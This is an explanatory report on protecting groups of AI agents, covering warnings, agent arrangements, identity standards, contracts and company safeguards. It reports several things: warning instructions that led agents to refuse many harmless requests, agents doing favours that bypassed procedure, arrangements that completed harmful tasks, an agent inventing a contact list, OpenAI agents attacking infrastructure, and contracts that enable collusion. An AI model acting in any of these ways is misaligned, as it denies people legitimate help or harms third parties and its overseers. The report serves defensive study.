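The instructions made agents treat almost anything unusual as suspicious. When told to stop harmful messages from spreading, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o saved the lab 100% of the time, up from 81%, but accepted only 17% of harmless requests, down from 92%.

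The false memories did not reduce cooperation on average, so the "tax" in the paper's title applies mainly to the instructions. An agent may learn what a harmful request looks like from a concrete example, but have to guess from a general warning. The memory of simply refusing may not have helped, though, since a rise from 77% to 83% in 180 runs could be chance.

Whether an instruction is worth using depends on how rare attacks are. The simple warning saved the lab in about 10.5 more attacks out of 100, but made agents refuse about 35 more harmless requests out of 100. If agents receive 100 unusual but harmless requests for every attack, the warning makes them refuse about 330 more of these requests for each disaster it prevents. A chemistry lab might accept that, but a travel agency probably wouldn't.

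Accepting strange requests is only a rough measure of cooperation, and Peigné and colleagues did not test whether the lab still got its research done. Their attacks were also simple and not designed to get around the protections.

Agents can also be too helpful to other agents that mean no harm. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents with separate goals and no reward for cooperating often did each other favours. Each action was within the rules, but together the actions bypassed the procedure they should have followed. For example, a warehouse agent might move another agent's order up the queue and so delay parts that an absent team needs. Rules that limited agents to their own tasks worked better than rules that only required them to send requests elsewhere. Penalties for harm, and feedback about consequences, reduced harmful favours without ending cooperation.

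### Rearranging the group

Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, changed how agents worked together without changing their models. They gave 13 arrangements of agents harmful tasks, as a malicious user might, and ordinary tasks to measure how well the agents performed. The tasks involved browsing the web, writing code or operating a desktop computer.

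In a *star*, a coordinator splits up the task and the other agents talk only to it. In a *chain*, each agent passes its output to the next. In a *mesh*, all the agents can message each other and see the whole task. The table gives the share of tasks that GPT-4o agents completed.

| Arrangement | Harmful browser tasks | Ordinary browser tasks | Harmful coding tasks | Ordinary coding tasks | Harmful desktop tasks |
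|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10% | 93% | 9% | 58% | 5% |
| Coordinator and one worker | 5% | 83% | 14% | 60% | 2% |
| Star with four specialists | 31% | 98% | 18% | 48% | 9% |
| Chain of four specialists | 16% | 95% | 43% | 56% | 16% |
| Mesh of four specialists | 7% | 81% | 21% | 54% | 14% |
| The same mesh with shared memory | 8% | 98% | 15% | 62% | 18% |

No arrangement was safest for every type of task. The star was the riskiest of the three layouts for browsing and the safest for coding. The mesh with shared memory looks excellent for browsing but had the highest figure for desktop tasks. The desktop result is weak evidence because there were only 44 harmful tasks, and the counts were eight for the mesh and two for a single agent.

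In the browser tests, the star completed slightly more ordinary tasks than a single agent and three times as many harmful ones, so an owner could not have found the problem by checking performance on ordinary tasks. With two specialists instead of four, the star completed 38% of the harmful tasks. Hagag and colleagues suggest that specialists receive fragments that look harmless, while the coordinator splits up the task without judging whether it is safe. In the coding chain, a harmful request that had passed the design stage probably looked like an ordinary specification to later agents.

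In some tests, the choice of model mattered even more than the arrangement. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks and about 1% of the coding tasks in any arrangement tested. Qwen3-VL, an open model, completed 9% alone and 40% in a star arrangement with two specialists. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) argues that the pattern of communication determines a group's behaviour and that training individual agents well does not reliably make the group safe. GPT-5.4's results suggest that good training can make the pattern matter much less, at least when a user asks for something harmful.

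Hagag and colleagues did not test planted messages, poisoned memories or hostile agents inside the group, so an arrangement that resists a malicious user could still be easy for an outsider to exploit. They also left out dedicated safeguards, such as an agent that only checks the others' work.

### Proving who an agent is

An agent that deals with unfamiliar parties needs a way to identify them. Two technical standards partly address this. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents find and message each other.

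The Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses OAuth, a common web system that lets a user give a program a limited pass, called a token, instead of a password. A token might let a travel agent read a calendar but not delete anything. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) made this kind of authorization optional. The July 2026 version of the standard, Model Context Protocol (2026), requires any service that issues tokens to use OAuth 2.1. According to Sage IT's *what oauth model does mcp use*, a tool must also check that a token is meant for it, so a dishonest calendar service can't use a customer's calendar token at the customer's bank.

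Someone still has to decide which services to trust. Tabata (2026) notes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that one MCP connection can involve several systems and organisations, not just a user and an application.

In A2A, each agent publishes a card that describes what it can do, where to send it work and how to log in. An attacker who altered the card could redirect that work. The card's owner can sign it cryptographically, and other agents can check the signature against a key they already trust. AG2's *card signing* explains that an encrypted connection protects a card only on its way to the reader, while a signature still works after someone has stored the card or passed it on. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry group that works on agent standards, calls an unsigned card "a suggestion". It also advises treating every card as untrusted text, because its descriptions could contain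 a prompt injection.

A valid signature shows who signed an agent's card and that nobody has changed it since, but *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* notes that it does not show the agent is safe or reliable. A supplier's agent with a genuine card can still falsely tell a shop that the manager has approved a larger order. The supplier may be lying, its agent may be compromised, or the agent may have believed a false message. The shop can only check whether the order was approved by asking its manager.

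The same weakness would have let the yellow balloon request through identity checks at every step, because each agent after the first received it from a genuine colleague. A narrow permission could have stopped it, since a purchasing agent whose token covered only venue bookings could not have bought balloons. But that agent also could not have bought a projector the firm needed without a person approving the exception.

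Reliable identities would also make it easier to hold agents' owners liable for harm, unless one owner can sign cards under several names. These standards specify what software should check but give no figures for how many attacks the checks prevent.

### Changing what agents gain

*Mechanism design* is the branch of economics for designing rules, such as those of the VCG auction, under which self-interested players produce a good result. A contract can also fix the polling game, in which two agents overload a server because each gains by polling fast.

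Suppose both owners agree that an agent that polls fast must pay *t* to one that polls slowly. If B polls slowly, A gets 3 by polling slowly and 4 − *t* by polling fast. If B polls fast, A gets 1 + *t* by polling slowly and 2 by polling fast. When *t* is more than 1, A does better by polling slowly in both cases. The same is true for B, so both agents poll slowly and neither pays.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested contracts and three other mechanisms. Six models, each told to maximise its own points, played four games with this kind of conflict. A score of 0% meant the models did only as well as if all had acted selfishly, and 100% meant they did as well as if all had cooperated.

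| Mechanism | How it works | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Players meet once | 7% |
| Reputation | Players change partners but can see past choices | 23–32% |
| Repetition | The same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time | 59% |
| Mediator | Players can let a third party choose for them, using a plan they voted for | 70% |
| Contract | Players vote on payments that depend on what each one does | 80% |

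In theory, each of these mechanisms allows full cooperation. In practice, reputation did worst, which is a bad sign for markets that rely on reviews, especially if sellers can write reviews under false names. When users were simulated switching to whichever models earned the most, scores rose to 99–100% with repetition, mediators and contracts, so competition between models did not destroy cooperation.

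The software in these games saw every action and enforced every contract. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) argues that real contracts will always leave something out. Suppose the polling contract covers how often agents contact the server, but nobody can measure how large each request is. If large requests gain an agent 0.5 and reduce the other agent's payoff by 1, both agents send them and end up with 2.5 each. That is more than the 2 they got without the contract, but less than the 3 they would get if both kept their requests small.

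Huang and colleagues prove a general version of this. A contract must apply the same rule to all situations its terms don't distinguish, even if the best action differs between them. If selfish agents have a reason to avoid the best action in some of those situations, the group does worse than it could. The proof assumes that every available contract has this flaw, so its relevance depends on whether real contracts do. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't hold when a contract can cover everything that matters.

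The paper's remedy is to build "prosocial" agents, which also value what others receive. Such an agent maximises

**its own payoff + λ × everyone's total payoff**

In the example, large requests add 0.5 to the agent's own payoff and take 0.5 off the total, so the agent stops sending them once λ is above 1.

Huang and colleagues tested contracts with five models in games where a contract could not measure how much effort each player made. In the prisoner's dilemma, models told to be selfish reached the best joint outcome in 39% of games with an enforced contract. Models told to maximise the group's total reached it in over 99% of games without any contract, though this comparison partly tests whether models follow instructions. Models given neither instruction reached the best outcome in 9% of games without a contract and 87% with an enforced one. They did about as well, at 89%, when nobody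 enforced the contract, so most of their improvement came from agreeing on one.

Agents can also find it hard to write a good contract. In a fishing simulation, agents often set catch limits far below what the lake could sustain, and they renegotiated in only 12% of the rounds in which their contract was provably wasteful. Enforced contracts therefore did not increase the total catch.

Prosocial agents are also easy to exploit. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that one selfish agent can make cooperation collapse, and suggest letting agents inspect each other's code before working together. That would be difficult when the agents belong to companies that keep their code secret. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* adds that prosocial training helps only when developers and users choose to use it.

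*Institutional AI* (2026) treats the safety of agent groups mainly as a problem of designing rewards, penalties and enforcement. But enforcers can also misbehave. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) studied systems in which agents supervise each other and found that models trained on a narrow set of harmful examples abused those systems.

The designer may not know what the agents want. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) builds this uncertainty into its theory and chooses rewards that allow for it. The theory requires agents to behave consistently enough for their behaviour to be described as preferences, but they don't need to have real desires. That condition is hard to meet for models whose choices change with the language of the prompt.

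### What a government and a company have done

The Australian government commissioned Gradient Institute's *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* and published it in August 2026. The report sorts protections by who can apply them.

- **One organisation runs all the agents.** It can require fixed message formats, mix different models, add an agent that keeps the others on task, and save earlier states to return to after a failure.
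- **Several organisations share a set of rules.** They can agree on testing, identity systems and ways to settle disputes, share monitoring data, and halt activity when agents' prices move together suspiciously.
- **Nobody is in charge.** An organisation can tightly restrict its agent, or let it deal only with agents that meet the same voluntary standards. The report says that the identity registers and reputation systems needed for this are not widely established.

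One of its examples shows why an owner might want to return to an earlier state. In a public experiment, an agent imagined a contact list and asked another agent to use it. That agent created an empty file whose name suggested it held 93 contacts. The rest of the group concluded someone had damaged a real list and put all their effort into recovering it, although people repeatedly told them it had never existed.

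Gradient Institute suggests countering false identities by limiting each person to one basic credential and making it possible to recognise agents with the same owner. Honest users would lose some anonymity. The report presents these measures as options.

OpenAI announced changes to its testing and training after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It is isolating tests more strictly, putting more barriers between risky tests and the internet, and checking those barriers continuously with simulated attacks. It now requires monitoring of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol that it trains or tests with tools. It is also building training exercises to teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions and stay within their original task.

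New rules clarify who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

OpenAI paused some training of new models to make these changes, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. The company describes the cost and delay as significant but gives no figures.

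OpenAI also found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the hacking test could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. It does not give the underlying rates, and it measured this only after the attack. If the result holds, safeguards OpenAI already had would have prevented much of the danger. But a test of a model's full hacking ability may have to leave out some of these safeguards, so such tests still need strong isolation.

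### How the measures compare, and where they clash

| Protection | Attack surface addressed | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warnings | Messages | Small simulation with 2024 models: successful attacks fell from 23% to 12–13% | Agents accepted 52–61% of harmless requests instead of 87% |
| False memory of refusing and warning others | Messages, memory | Same simulation: successful attacks fell to 10% | None measured |
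| Limiting agents to their own tasks | Shared resources | Simulated workplaces: fewer harmful favours | Loses some useful help |
| Changing roles, links and shared memory | Messages, memory, tools | Three sets of test tasks, with conflicting results | Can reduce ordinary performance, and each system needs its own test |
| Tokens and signed cards | Identity, tools | Technical standards, with no measured effect on attacks | Managing keys and permissions |
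| Contracts and mediators | Incentives | Small games: cooperation score rose from 7% to 70–80% | Needs enforcement and misses hidden behaviour |
| Prosocial instructions | Incentives | Small games and a fishing simulation | One selfish agent can exploit the group |
| Isolation and monitoring | Tools, shared resources | OpenAI's review of its own incident | Engineering work and delayed training |

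Researchers have tested the warnings, false memories, task limits, contracts and prosocial instructions only in small simulations. The study of arrangements used more realistic tasks, but no real customers. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists as an open problem how to protect large groups of agents without making them much less efficient.

Some of these measures work against each other. Making agents wary helps them resist planted messages, but prosocial agents are useful only if they cooperate. In theory, a prosocial agent counts everyone's interests and would refuse a favour that harms an absent team, but a real agent may consider only the colleague who is asking.

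Giving agents narrow jobs and fixed message formats limits what a compromised agent can do, but it can also hide a task's purpose from agents that would have refused it. Showing every agent the whole task gives each a better chance of noticing harm, but it also exposes more agents to secrets and planted text. Gradient Institute recommends a coordinator to keep a group on task, but the star layout, where a central agent coordinates the others, was the riskiest in Hagag and colleagues' browser tests with GPT-4o.

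Contracts and mediators can also help agents collude. The payment that stops two companies from overloading a server would be just as effective at stopping umbrella stalls from cutting their prices. A market that enforces agents' contracts would therefore need to check their terms, or it could enforce a cartel.
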